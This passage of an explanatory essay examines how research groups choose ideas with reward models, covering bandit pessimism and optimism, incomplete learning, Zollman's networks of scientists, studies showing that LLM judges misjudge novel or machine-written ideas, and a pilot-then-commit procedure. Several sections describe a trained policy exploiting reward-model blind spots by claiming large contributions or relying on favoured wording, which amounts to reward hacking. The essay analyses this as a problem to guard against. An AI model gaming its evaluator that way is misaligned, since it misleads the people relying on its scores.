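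Their theorems assume that every option has at least one observation and that its average is an unbiased estimate of its true value. A reward model with systematic errors violates the second assumption. A policy searching for high scores can also keep generating bad proposals that the data do not cover, and optimism does worst in that situation. The case for pessimism therefore depends more on this search than on the data being offline.

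### Evidence only about approved ideas

Even when results return to the reward model, they may never include the kinds of ideas it underrates. In the ten-round example, exact results came back after every trial under both pessimism and the greedy choice, but none of them gave any information about C. Under pessimism, the gap between the lower bounds of A and C even grew from 2.5 to 3, because A's rose from 5.5 to 6 while C's stayed at 3.0.

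A greedy group will therefore try an idea that the reward model overrates and discover the mistake, but it won't try an idea that the model underrates, so that mistake can last indefinitely. Checking the retrained model's accuracy on completed projects won't reveal the problem, because those projects don't include the kinds of ideas the group rejected.

A bad start can have the same effect even when the reward model is initially fair. Suppose a group knows from long experience that conventional projects succeed half the time. An unfamiliar kind succeeds 60% of the time, but the group doesn't know this. If the group is greedy, it continues with the unfamiliar kind until fewer than half of those trials have succeeded, then returns to conventional projects for good. The probability that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6, so the group abandons the better kind two-thirds of the time. If the unfamiliar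 kind began with five more successes than failures, the probability would be (0.4/0.6)⁶, or about 9%.

The bandit literature calls this incomplete learning. With positive probability, the chooser will try the best option only finitely many times, even if the process never ends. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, traces the result to Rothschild (1974). Incomplete learning can happen even to a gambler who follows the optimal strategy, if the gambler values present wins more than future ones. Giving up on an uncertain line of research can therefore be rational for an impatient group. According to the survey, the corresponding strategy learns completely when future wins count as much as present ones.

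In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) study a long sequence of people who each choose once between two options after seeing all the earlier results. Each person may rate an option anywhere within its confidence bounds. If the bounds have a fixed confidence level, the chance that almost everyone chooses the worse option doesn't vanish as the number of people grows, so the expected total loss grows in proportion to that number. With any degree of pessimism, the probability of this failure is similar to that under the greedy choice.

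A few optimists can greatly help others who see their results. Banihashem and colleagues show that if everyone ranks options by the upper bound, the chance of failure falls exponentially as the confidence parameter increases. If only a tenth of people do, the part of the loss bound that grows with the number of people keeps the same form, and the fixed part becomes ten times as large.

Greedy choosers can also learn well without optimists in some settings. Banihashem and colleagues mention earlier results showing this when people's circumstances vary widely and rewards follow a linear formula, so trying what seems best for one person also gives information about rewards for others. Research groups with different specialties might similarly try ideas that a single group would reject, but this would help only if the reward model generalized correctly from one specialty to another.

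*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for when greedy choice succeeds in the long run if the reward structure is known. Roughly, learning an inferior option's true value must be enough to show that it is inferior. Suppose a group knew that every topic has at least one idea worth 7 or more. If it found that A was worth 6, it would know to keep looking. Without that knowledge, a result of 6 that matches A's estimate gives the group no reason to try C.

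### Zollman's communities of scientists

*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) applied a similar model to scientists who share their results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes its details. Each scientist chooses between an established method that succeeds 50% of the time and a new one that succeeds 50.1% of the time. The scientists don't know whether the new method is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, they apply their preferred method 1,000 times and update their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. If they all prefer the established method, they get no more evidence about the new one and remain wrong.

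In Zollman's model, communities were more likely to settle on the better method when each scientist saw fewer colleagues' results, although they took longer. In a fully connected community, one unlucky set of results can lead everyone to drop the new method at once. With fewer connections, some scientists continue using it and produce the evidence that later convinces the others. In a 2010 version of the model, strong initial beliefs could have the same effect, because scientists who held them kept several approaches in use for a while.

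Rosenstock and colleagues found that limiting communication helps only in a small range of conditions. With ten scientists, a fully connected community and a ring, where each scientist has two contacts, differed in reliability by under 2 percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time. The difference disappeared at success rates of 52.5% and above. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community was right 99.12% of the time after an average of 20 rounds, while the ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

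The effect is larger when there are few scientists, little data per round and only a small difference between the methods. Unconventional research often involves few people and little data, so the effect could be larger there. But in Zollman's original setting, a community that chooses wrongly gives up only one success in every 1,000 trials. The result is more worrying when the data are too sparse to reveal a larger difference.

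Other models give mixed results. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changed Zollman's assumptions about how scientists interact, how they assess theories and what counts as success, and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on the conditions. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) simulated a network of real contacts that changed over time. Communities reached the wrong consensus only when everyone was connected and the problem was difficult. However, the changing network was less likely to reach the right consensus than most comparison networks.

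The best-known historical example is also doubtful. Many philosophers have written that doctors abandoned the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers because of a misleading 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analyzed English-language publications from the preceding decade and found hardly any active work on the hypothesis. If so, the rapid spread of Palmer's results cannot explain why researchers abandoned it. Radomski and colleagues argue that other historical examples of this effect may be hard to find.

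The ulcer case may still illustrate incomplete learning. Radomski and colleagues report that early researchers blamed the wrong bacteria, that later studies failed to replicate their results, and that hardly anyone followed up a small 1940 study that found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients. The failure of poor versions of the bacterial hypothesis may have discouraged researchers from testing better ones. But successful treatments aimed at stomach acid also drew researchers away.

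If many groups share a reward model, their research community could behave like Zollman's fully connected network, because every group would receive the same ranking and neglect the same ideas. Restricting access to results is one remedy. Another is for scientists to sometimes try the method that currently looks worse, as they do in a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman that Rosenstock and colleagues reexamined. Limited communication was better when scientists did this 5% of the time, but full communication was better when they did it 35% of the time. Both differences faded when the methods were easy to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that a community can share all its data and still avoid settling too early if some of its members keep investigating the less promising theory.

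## How reward models misjudge unconventional ideas

Groups that share a reward model also share its mistakes, and the right remedy depends on whether those mistakes are biased, meaning that scores for a kind of idea are too high or too low on average. Uncertainty means only that the scores could be wrong in either direction, and nobody can tell which. A confidence width gives the size of a possible error but not its direction. Pessimism therefore helps when scores are too high and makes the error worse when they are too low, while optimism does the reverse.

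### Errors that an ensemble shares

Suppose a group trains ten reward models on the same labels and uses their disagreement as the width. Each model's score for an idea then has three parts:

score = r\* + shared error + individual error

Averaging the ten scores reduces the individual errors, and the spread of the scores indicates how large those errors are. The shared error moves all ten scores by the same amount, so it neither averages out nor adds to the spread. Idea C has a true value of 7.5. If the shared error is −2 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, the scores cluster around 5.5, and two standard deviations on either side give bounds of 5 and 6. The true value is 1.5 points above the upper bound, and training more models would only bring the average closer to 5.5.

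A group that knew about this bias could add 2 points to the score of every idea like C and keep the narrow width. If it suspected a bias but didn't know the direction, it would need a much larger width, such as the 2.5 points in the invented example. The group couldn't use disagreement among the ten models to estimate how large the width should be.

While building a benchmark for their own reward model, Xin and colleagues found an error that other reward models seem to share. Part of the benchmark consists of 50 pairs of ideas. Each pair has one idea from a conference submission and one that a language model wrote on the same topic or research question. Two experts picked the better idea in each pair. Eight general-purpose reward models, trained to score chatbot responses, agreed with the experts on only 8% to 41% of the pairs, while guessing would give 50%. Xin and colleagues attribute this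 to a strong bias toward machine-written text.

Combining the eight models would not have helped much. They averaged 22.5% accuracy, or 1.8 correct choices per pair, and a majority needs five, so a majority vote could have been right on at most 36% of the pairs. Half of the models were built on Llama 3 base models, which might explain some of the agreement, but the other half also scored below 50%.

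### Labels that undervalue novel work

A reward model can learn a bias by predicting its labels accurately. Suppose reviewers who compare two equally good ideas choose the conventional one 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the unconventional idea's score ends up 0.85 points below the other. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't remove it.

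*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) used an experiment in a real grant competition to study how reviewers treat novelty. An American medical school asked for short proposals on endocrine disease and received 150. The 142 reviewers, all successful medical researchers, each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. They didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

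To measure novelty, a librarian labeled each proposal with standard medical subject terms, and Boudreau and colleagues calculated what share of the possible pairs of a proposal's terms had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of medical literature. They had enough background information on the applicants to analyze 689 of the scores. After adjusting for topic, the applicant's publication record and proposal features such as length, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel one (standard error 0.64). This is a large effect, since the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6.

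Among the less novel proposals, additional novelty raised the score, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth, which the straight-line estimate does not show. Reviewers seem to have preferred moderate novelty.

The experiment doesn't establish that the low scores were wrong. Boudreau and colleagues could randomize which reviewer read which proposal, but not how novel a proposal was, and they had no measure of true value. They acknowledge that highly novel proposals may be worse on average. They still consider misjudgment the better explanation, partly because risky proposals should vary more in quality, but the scores of the most novel ones varied no more than those of the others.

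That last result also matters for confidence widths, because a panel of reviewers resembles an ensemble. If reviewers disagree no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, a width based on their disagreement will be about the same for both. Novel proposals would then rank low under pessimism, optimism and the greedy choice alike. The result also suggests that funders who choose disputed proposals will not necessarily find the most novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that averaging more reviews would not remove the discount for novelty.

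Pessimism could penalize an idea twice for being hard to judge. One explanation Boudreau and colleagues consider is that people dislike options whose chances they can't estimate, and mark them down. If reviewers do this, their scores already resemble lower confidence bounds. A reward model trained on those scores would reproduce the discount in r̂, and subtracting b would apply it again.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers whose expertise was furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose expertise was closest. They think this is because specialists notice more flaws. An unconventional proposal might therefore regain some of the points it loses for novelty if it goes to reviewers from other fields. Language models are starting to act as reviewers too, and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that their reviews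 focus on technical validity and give less weight to novelty than expert reviews do.

Citations have a different problem, which is delay. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed for 14 years 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had combined, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant areas. Only 11% of articles met this definition. They classed the top 1% in each field as highly novel.

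Over 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% in their field than comparable papers with no new combinations. But they were less likely to be top cited in the first three years, and their advantage appeared only from the fourth. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a clear advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with 18% lower impact factors, and much of their success came from citations in other fields.

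A reward model trained on early citations would therefore learn to underrate some of the papers that later do best. This also affects evaluation, because the citation pairs in Xin and colleagues' benchmark come from papers less than two years old. A reward model could score higher on these pairs by predicting early citations more accurately, including how slowly highly novel work gathers them at first.

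The long-run advantage is also small in absolute terms. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming top-cited, a comparable highly novel paper with 40% higher odds has a chance of about 1.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers' citation counts were 15% more dispersed. These results support including some novel ideas in a set when only the best one matters, but not giving every novel idea a higher score. They also describe published papers, which had already passed peer review, whereas a language model's unusual proposals have had no such screening.

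Unpublished ideas get no citations. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which applicants abandoned between a third and a half of the projects that funders had rejected. If reviewers reject novel proposals more often, the citation record will lack many of the cases that could show whether the reviewers were right.

### Text that reads better than the idea

A proposal has no results yet, so its score depends entirely on its text. Xin and colleagues' benchmark tests how well existing evaluators can judge ideas from text alone. Each review-based pair matches an accepted submission with a rejected one from the same conference and research area, with average review scores at least 0.5 apart. Each citation-based pair matches closely related papers released within the same three months, one of which had at least 30 citations and at least twice the other's daily citation rate. A language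 model then rewrote each paper as a short research plan without results or recognizable names.

They tested 23 existing evaluators. The best result on review-based pairs was 62.8%, from the language model Qwen3.8-27B with an ordinary reviewing prompt. GPT-5.5 scored 58.0%. During the benchmark's development, a trivial rule that picks the plan mentioning more baselines (existing methods to compare the new one against) scored 57.0%. The best result on citation-based pairs was 60.6%, from the Scientific Judge of Tong and colleagues.

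Two AI researchers ranked a sample of the plans, and their choices matched the reviewers' decisions in 88% of pairs and the citation results in 84%. The plans therefore contained enough information for better judgments than the evaluators made.

Scientific Judge did much worse on the 50 pairs of human- and machine-written ideas, agreeing with the experts only 20% of the time. It had learned from abstracts of real papers, and the research plans may have been too different for that training to carry over. The low score is still a concern for anyone using it to train a policy. All the candidates compared during Scientific Thinker's training were machine-written, so a general preference for machine text could not decide between them. But the features that caused that preference could still make one candidate beat another, and training would make those features more common.

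Xin and colleagues trained a reward model that improved on all of these results. Their better version reached 67.8% accuracy on review-based pairs and 72.4% on citation-based pairs. It picked the best of four ideas about 41% of the time on both kinds of data, compared with 25% for guessing and 34% to 37% for the best existing evaluators. On the human and machine-written pairs, its choices matched the experts' 98% of the time.

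This last figure is hard to interpret because the training data included 826 pairs in which the human idea was assumed to be better. Xin and colleagues tested whether the model had merely learned to recognize human authorship, using 60 pairs chosen so that the machine-written idea was stronger. A model that recognized only authorship would have been wrong every time, but theirs was right in 76.7% of cases and a second version in 71.6%, so it had evidently learned more than that. The drop from 98% may mean that authorship still influenced its scores, though the new pairs could also have been harder.

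One result seems to contradict this poor record for existing language models. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *LigBench* that GPT-5 picked the submission with the higher review score in 82.0% of 269 pairs. The papers came from 2024 and 2025 conferences with public reviews, so GPT-5 may have seen some of the outcomes during training. The newer GPT-5.5 scored only 58.0% on the more recent papers used by Xin and colleagues. The two benchmarks also describe ideas in different formats, which could explain some of the gap. In both studies, training on pairs improved accuracy. A small model in the LigBench study improved from 51.4% to 71.4%.

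Xin and colleagues found that most of the evaluators in their study judged significance best, which they attribute to the way researchers describe the contributions of significant ideas. Nearly all the evaluators were weak at judging feasibility. A policy trained against such an evaluator could raise its scores by claiming large contributions, with little risk that an impractical plan would lower them. Xin and colleagues' own model judged feasibility well, so this weakness is not inevitable.

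### When old ideas score as new

Evaluators sometimes give high novelty scores to ideas that have already been published. Xin and colleagues tested four evaluators on 50 research plans taken from papers released between January and October 2025. They counted any novelty score of at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a mistake. The error rate ranged from 42% to 100% across the evaluators.

Access to the literature did not solve the problem. One system with web search found the original paper for 48% of the plans and had the lowest error rate, 42%, while another found it for only 14%. A third system, which searches a database of linked papers, retrieved the original for 80% of the plans but still rated every plan as novel, so it failed to use the evidence it had retrieved. Xin and colleagues did not include their own reward model in this test, and that model outputs only an overall score,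 not a separate score for novelty.

These mistakes make good unconventional ideas harder to find, though they differ from undervaluing such ideas. If proposals get a bonus for judged novelty, part of it will go to those that repeat published work in unfamiliar words.

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found that language models misjudged ideas at both ends of the novelty scale. They collected 1,381 ideas from conference submissions whose reviewers had largely agreed about their novelty, and put the reviewers' ratings on a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven language models from 2024 and 2025 then rated the 277 ideas in the test set, with summaries of related papers available. None of the models correctly identified any idea in the lowest category, and five of the seven didn't correctly identify any in the highest.

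The models mostly gave ratings of 3 or 4. Their average error was between 0.93 and 1.04 points, worse than the 0.86 from always answering 3. Their written explanations were much better than their ratings and often made the same arguments as the reviewers. The seven models would agree fairly closely in an ensemble, because they all tend to avoid extreme ratings. They therefore underrate the most novel ideas and overrate the least novel ones, so no single bonus or penalty could correct both errors.

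Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six newer judges in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* and found that their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. They took highly rated conference submissions that most reviewers had praised for originality and paired each with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated from only the name of the research area. In one version of the prompt, they told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When they removed the mention of reviewers and just asked which idea was novel, GPT-5.4 changed its answer on 55.8% of the pairs and its accuracy fell by 52.6 points, to below 50%.

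Their labels assume that the submission is always the more novel idea. To check this, they asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs without knowing the source of either idea, including 25 pairs that their most accurate judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the machine-written ideas novel. This is one expert's opinion, but it suggests that the judge really had overvalued the machine-written ideas in those 25 pairs.

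Giving the judges related papers sometimes helped, but it could also mislead them. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which a correct judgment became wrong after the judge received such papers. In one, the judge first accepted a new combination of two concepts as novel, but after seeing a separate paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ones. In another, the judge correctly recognized an idea as a collection of known parts, then changed its answer to novel because the retrieved papers didn't contain the whole collection.

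A group could roughly estimate this kind of instability by varying the prompt and measuring how much the score changes. This would be useful because a score that depends on a sentence about reviewers in the prompt deserves little trust. The test would not reveal the tendency toward middle ratings, which could persist under every wording.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

Another way to check a judge is to see which ideas other researchers later pursued. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had a language model write 200 ideas on ten AI topics as if the date were June 2023. The model could search earlier papers for half of the ideas and had only the topic for the rest. Jiang then compared each idea with 27,589 papers published over the next 30 months. If at least one paper was similar enough, the idea's score depended on the paper's citations and on whether a leading conference had accepted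 it. Otherwise, the idea got zero.

A second language model had judged the same ideas and given the two groups almost identical overall ratings, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, although 81% of the ideas based on earlier papers had a match and only 42% of the others did. Among the 100 ideas based on earlier papers, the rank correlation between judged novelty and Jiang's score was −0.29, meaning that ideas the judge rated as more novel were less likely to resemble important later work. In the other group the correlation was −0.14, which was not statistically significant.

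Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel, and some of the examples fit this explanation. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a broad proposal for a game-theoretic framework that matched no paper, but 7.33 to a specific proposal for making image generators more efficient that matched a paper with 53 citations.

But even a judge that recognized novelty perfectly would probably produce a negative correlation, because other researchers are less likely to publish something close to an unusual idea. Suppose half of the 100 ideas are conventional and 92% of them have a match, while the other half are novel and 70% have one. The overall match rate is then 81%, as in the study. A judge that sorted all 100 ideas correctly would still produce a correlation of about −0.28 between novelty and having a match.

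The score favors predictable directions because an excellent idea that nobody else thought of gets zero, just like a worthless one. C and D could therefore both end up at the bottom. Jiang acknowledges this and considers it an acceptable tradeoff for measuring whether ideas anticipate real research trends. It's a serious limitation for a group looking for neglected ideas.

A match with a leading conference paper is worth 0.4 points by itself, and the median score for ideas based on earlier papers was 0.403, so a typical score probably reflects the conference and hardly any citations. The model that wrote the ideas was also trained on data up to December 2023, six months after the supposed date, so its training data may have included some of the papers it was credited with anticipating.

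### Scores before and after the work

The most direct evidence of overvaluation comes from carrying out the ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up to the idea-generation study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, describes an experiment in which 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. Experts had written some of the ideas and a language model had written the others. Reviewers' scores for the machine-written ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ones on all four measures. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes:

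| Measure | Machine-written ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers scored the machine-written ones higher on expected effectiveness than the human-written ones, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards the machine-written ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although this difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted as one observation. Reviewers of finished projects could see experimental results, and they applied a stricter standard of rigor than reviewers of proposals. A stricter standard alone would have lowered both groups' scores, so it doesn't explain why scores for the machine-written ideas fell so much more.

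Here the first scores came from human experts, so a reward model can overvalue ideas because of its training labels as well as its interpretation of the text. A model trained on those scores would have learned to favor the machine-written ideas. This seems to conflict with the grant experiment, in which reviewers gave lower scores to novel proposals, but the two studies measured novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted rare combinations of subject terms, while reviewers in the later experiment rated how novel an idea seemed to them. Reviewers could easily undervalue ideas that combine distant subjects and overvalue ideas that are described as new.

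### Telling C from D

Ideas C and D represent these two errors. C's estimate is 2 points too low and D's is 2.5 points too high. The table shows their scores after a penalty or a bonus, first with the invented example's width of 2.5 and then with a width of 0.5, which an ensemble might produce if its members share both errors.

| Case | True value | Score with width 2.5 | Score with width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
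| C, underrated, with a penalty | 7.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| C, underrated, with a bonus | 7.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| D, overrated, with a penalty | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| D, overrated, with a bonus | 4.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

With the larger width, the penalty brings D's score down to its true value but leaves C 4.5 points too low. The bonus brings C within half a point of its true value but makes D 5 points too high. With the smaller width of 0.5, C and D appear as well understood as the conventional idea A, which has the same width, so pessimism picks D, as do optimism and the greedy choice.

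As an easy first test, a group could rewrite each proposal several times in plain language without changing its content, then score every version. D's score should fall, because it depends on the wording, while C's should stay about the same. The group would need to average over several versions and prompts, since Sternlicht and colleagues found that judges remained unstable even when all the ideas were in a common format. Even if the test showed that D's score was inflated, C's estimate of 5.5 would still be below A's 6.

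The group would need results to find out that C is underrated. It would have to carry out a random sample of unconventional ideas, including some with low scores, because a sample of top-scoring ideas would contain many like D and few like C. It would record each idea's score and coverage in advance, then have people who don't know the scores evaluate the finished work. The experiment with 43 researchers had the necessary random assignment, but it compared machine-written ideas with human ones rather than well-covered ideas with poorly covered ones.

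If the result of one project differs from the idea's true value with a standard deviation of 2 points, estimating the average error for one kind of idea to within half a point takes about 62 projects at 95% confidence. The group also has to sort the ideas by kind before looking at the results. In an even mixture of ideas like C and D, the errors of −2 and +2.5 average to +0.25, so the reward model would look almost unbiased. The group could sort the ideas by how much each proposal's score falls after rewriting.

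The measure of success must not repeat the bias of the training labels. Experimental results are the safest choice where the field allows them. If the group used citations, it would have to wait at least four years for highly novel work and nine for moderately novel work, judging by the citation histories of the papers from 2001.

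## Optimistic testing followed by cautious commitment

Few groups could afford 62 finished projects just to measure the reward model's error for one kind of idea. A pilot study, a small trial of an idea, gives weaker evidence but costs much less. Pilots also let a group use both rules in turn. The group first runs pilots on the ideas with the highest upper bounds, which gives uncertain ideas a chance. After seeing the results, it spends most of its money on the idea with the highest lower bound.

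Some theory supports each half of this plan. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove that pessimism is efficient when a language model learns people's preferences from a fixed dataset, and that exploration helps when people can supply new judgments. Similarly, a research group can still gather new results when it chooses pilots, but it must commit to a full project using the data it already has. However, these are separate guarantees about language models' responses, and they don't show how a research group should divide its budget between pilots and a full project.

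### The procedure

The group starts with an estimate and a width for each idea, a total budget, and the costs of a pilot and a full project. It also needs a pilot error, e, chosen so that it believes a pilot's result will lie within e of the idea's true value. It then takes these steps:

1. Set aside the cost of one full project. The rest of the budget is for pilots.
2. Run a pilot of the idea with the highest upper bound among those that haven't had one.
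3. Narrow that idea's bounds to the values that fit both the old bounds and the pilot result, give or take e. Retrain the reward model on the result and recalculate the bounds of similar ideas.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pilot money runs out, or until one idea's lower bound is at least as high as every other idea's upper bound.
5. Carry out the idea with the highest lower bound.

If no value fits both the old bounds and the pilot result, either the bounds were too narrow or the pilot's error was underestimated, and the group should correct this before going on.

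Suppose the group has 12 units of money, a full project costs 10 and a pilot costs 1. The group can run two pilots and still afford a full project. Let e be 1, and suppose D's result gives the reward model no information about C. D has the highest upper bound, so the group pilots it first, and the result is 5. It pilots C second, and the result is 7.

| Idea | Bounds before | Pilot result | Bounds after | True value |
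|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 to 6.5 | None | 5.5 to 6.5 | 6 |
| C | 3.0 to 8.0 | 7 | 6.0 to 8.0 | 7.5 |
| D | 4.5 to 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 to 6.0 | 4.5 |

C now has the highest lower bound, so the group carries it out and gets 7.5. If the group had also chosen its pilots by the lower bound, it would have tested A and D, learned nothing about C, committed to A, and gotten 6. The two pilots gain 1.5 points for 2 units of money. They also reduce the possible loss. Before the pilots, the pessimistic choice was A, which could have been up to 2.5 points worse than C. Now it is C, which can be at most half a point worse than A and no worse than D.

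The outcome depends on how accurate the pilots are. With an e of 1.5, C's result could be anywhere from 6 to 9, and C's lower bound exceeds A's only if the result is above 7. If every result in that range is equally likely, the group misses C a third of the time.

Steps 2 to 4 closely resemble Bayesian optimization, a standard method for choosing which experiments to run when each is expensive. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, describe the usual loop, in which a model predicts each experiment's outcome and its own uncertainty, a formula picks the next experiment, and the result updates the model. The loop ends when the group reaches its objective or runs out of resources. AntBO, an antibody-design system they use as an example, is cautious even during testing because it proposes only sequences similar to antibodies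 known to be practical. A similar limit on research ideas would keep nonsense out of the pilots, but a tight limit would also exclude C.

### What a pilot is worth

A pilot is worth running only if its result could change the group's decision. If a familiar idea has bounds of 4.5 and 5.5, piloting it is useless even if the pilot is perfectly accurate and uses no resources, because A is worth at least 5.5.

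C is different. Suppose A is worth exactly 6, and half of C's width is again the standard deviation of a normal error. Without a pilot, a group that wants the highest expected value picks A. A perfect pilot would reveal that C is better about 34% of the time, and the chance to switch is worth 0.29 points on average. Errors in the pilot reduce this value:

| Standard deviation of the pilot's error | Average gain from a pilot of C |
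|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 2.5 | 0.06 |

If each point of true value is worth $1 million to the group, it should pay up to about $160,000 for the middle pilot but only about $57,000 for the least accurate one. Weitzman's rule for costly tests similarly compares cost with possible gain, but it assumes every test is perfect.

These figures assume that the group switches to C whenever C's updated average is above 6, which happens about 29% of the time with the middle pilot. A cautious group would switch only if C's lower bound, two standard deviations below its updated average, exceeded A's lower bound of 5.5. That happens about 2% of the time, so this pilot is almost useless to a cautious group. Reducing the standard deviation of the pilot's error to 0.5 would raise that chance to about 21%. A group that intends to commit cautiously should therefore run fewer, more accurate pilots.

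The group should also consider whether it needs to be cautious. If it is risk-neutral and its probabilities are reliable, it does best by choosing the idea with the highest updated average. Using the lower bound makes more sense if the group can't tolerate a failure, or if its updated averages may still contain errors like the one that inflated D's score.

### Finding the best option

Bandit researchers call this kind of problem best-arm identification. The learner tests several options, then recommends one, and is judged only on the quality of that recommendation. In one version, the number of tests is fixed and the learner tries to minimize the chance of a wrong choice. In another, the learner keeps testing until it reaches a chosen level of confidence. Step 4 of the procedure combines the two, since the group stops when it runs out of pilot money or when the answer is clear.

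This goal differs from that of the ten-round comparison, which added up the value of every trial. Suppose a group can run 100 pilots on two kinds of idea whose average values differ by 0.5 points, and that single results vary with a standard deviation of 2. If it runs 90 pilots on the better kind and 10 on the other, it loses a total of only 5 points compared with running all 100 on the better kind. But it has a 23% chance of recommending the wrong kind, because it has only 10 results for one of them. An even split loses 25 points but reduces the chance of a wrong recommendation to 11%.

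The ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule tends to split pilots unevenly because it is designed to maximize reward during testing. It is a sensible way to choose the first few pilots, when most ideas are still untested. If two kinds of idea remain close after that, the group should divide its remaining pilots between them, even if one is slightly ahead.

### Interviews as pilots

The evidence about choosing tests optimistically is better in hiring than in research. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) treats a company's choice of whom to interview as a contextual bandit problem. Like a pilot study, an interview takes some staff time and helps the company decide whether to make a larger commitment. The paper uses data on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as data science, from January 2016 to April 2019. The company rejected about 95% of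 applicants on their resumes alone, and about 90% of its interviews did not lead to a hire.

"Hiring as Exploration" used interviews from 2016 and 2017 to train a model to predict whether a company would hire an applicant after an interview. It then compared two ways of choosing among the 39,947 later applicants. The greedy one picked those with the highest predictions. The other added a bonus for characteristics far from the average in the training data, especially those that varied little in that data. The bonus had a weight of 1.96, as in a 95% confidence interval.

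Both models learned from new results after every 100 applicants. The study therefore compares optimism with a greedy model that also learns from feedback, which is a harder test for optimism than a predictor that never updates. According to MIT Sloan, an earlier version of the study also included such a predictor.

| Who chose the applicants | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
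|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Greedy model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploration bonus greatly changed who got an interview, and both models far outperformed the recruiters. The greedy model had the higher estimated hiring rate, and Li and colleagues suggest that the exploration model may have picked some weaker candidates in order to explore, especially early on. But among people the company had interviewed, the exploration model did better. The company hired 14.2% of those whom only the exploration model ranked in the top quarter, and 9.9% of those whom only the greedy model did.

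The expected benefit of optimism is learning, but Li and colleagues saw no sign in the real data that either model learned during the 16 months. Part of the problem was that the study used old records, so the models could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also chosen. If a model picked 50 theater majors and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it got results for only those five. The exploration model did learn faster in simulations where one group of applicants steadily improved until the company would have hired all of them.

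For research ideas, the study suggests that a bonus for unfamiliar features can widen the range of candidates with a modest loss in performance. It provides little evidence about how the bonus would work on proposals from a trained policy. Job applicants have a limited range of backgrounds and were not generated to score well with the model. A policy can write any number of bizarre proposals, and a bonus for being far from the average would rank many of them near the top. The study also measured success by the company's own hiring decisions, which correspond to passing a later review and not to the true value of a finished project.

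### Proposals with a champion

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) studies people who choose research projects somewhat optimistically. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), an American agency that funds risky energy technology, gets outside reviews of every full proposal but lets a program director decide which to recommend. The study covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each.

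The directors often departed from the reviewers' ranking. Of 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had chosen the same number of proposals in order of average score. When two proposals had the same average, directors tended to prefer the one whose reviewers disagreed more. This pattern was no longer statistically significant among proposals with at least three reviews, where the measure of disagreement is more reliable. The evidence was stronger that directors preferred proposals with one very high score. Each extra point in the highest score raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points when the lowest score was held constant. The lowest score made no clear difference when the highest was held constant.

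Choosing projects by the highest of their scores is optimistic, and choosing by the lowest is pessimistic. The low-ranked projects that directors selected anyway produced publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest about as often as the others. However, projects with a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The estimates are also imprecise. For publications, the data are consistent with anything from a 20-point disadvantage to a 9-point advantage for projects with low average scores.

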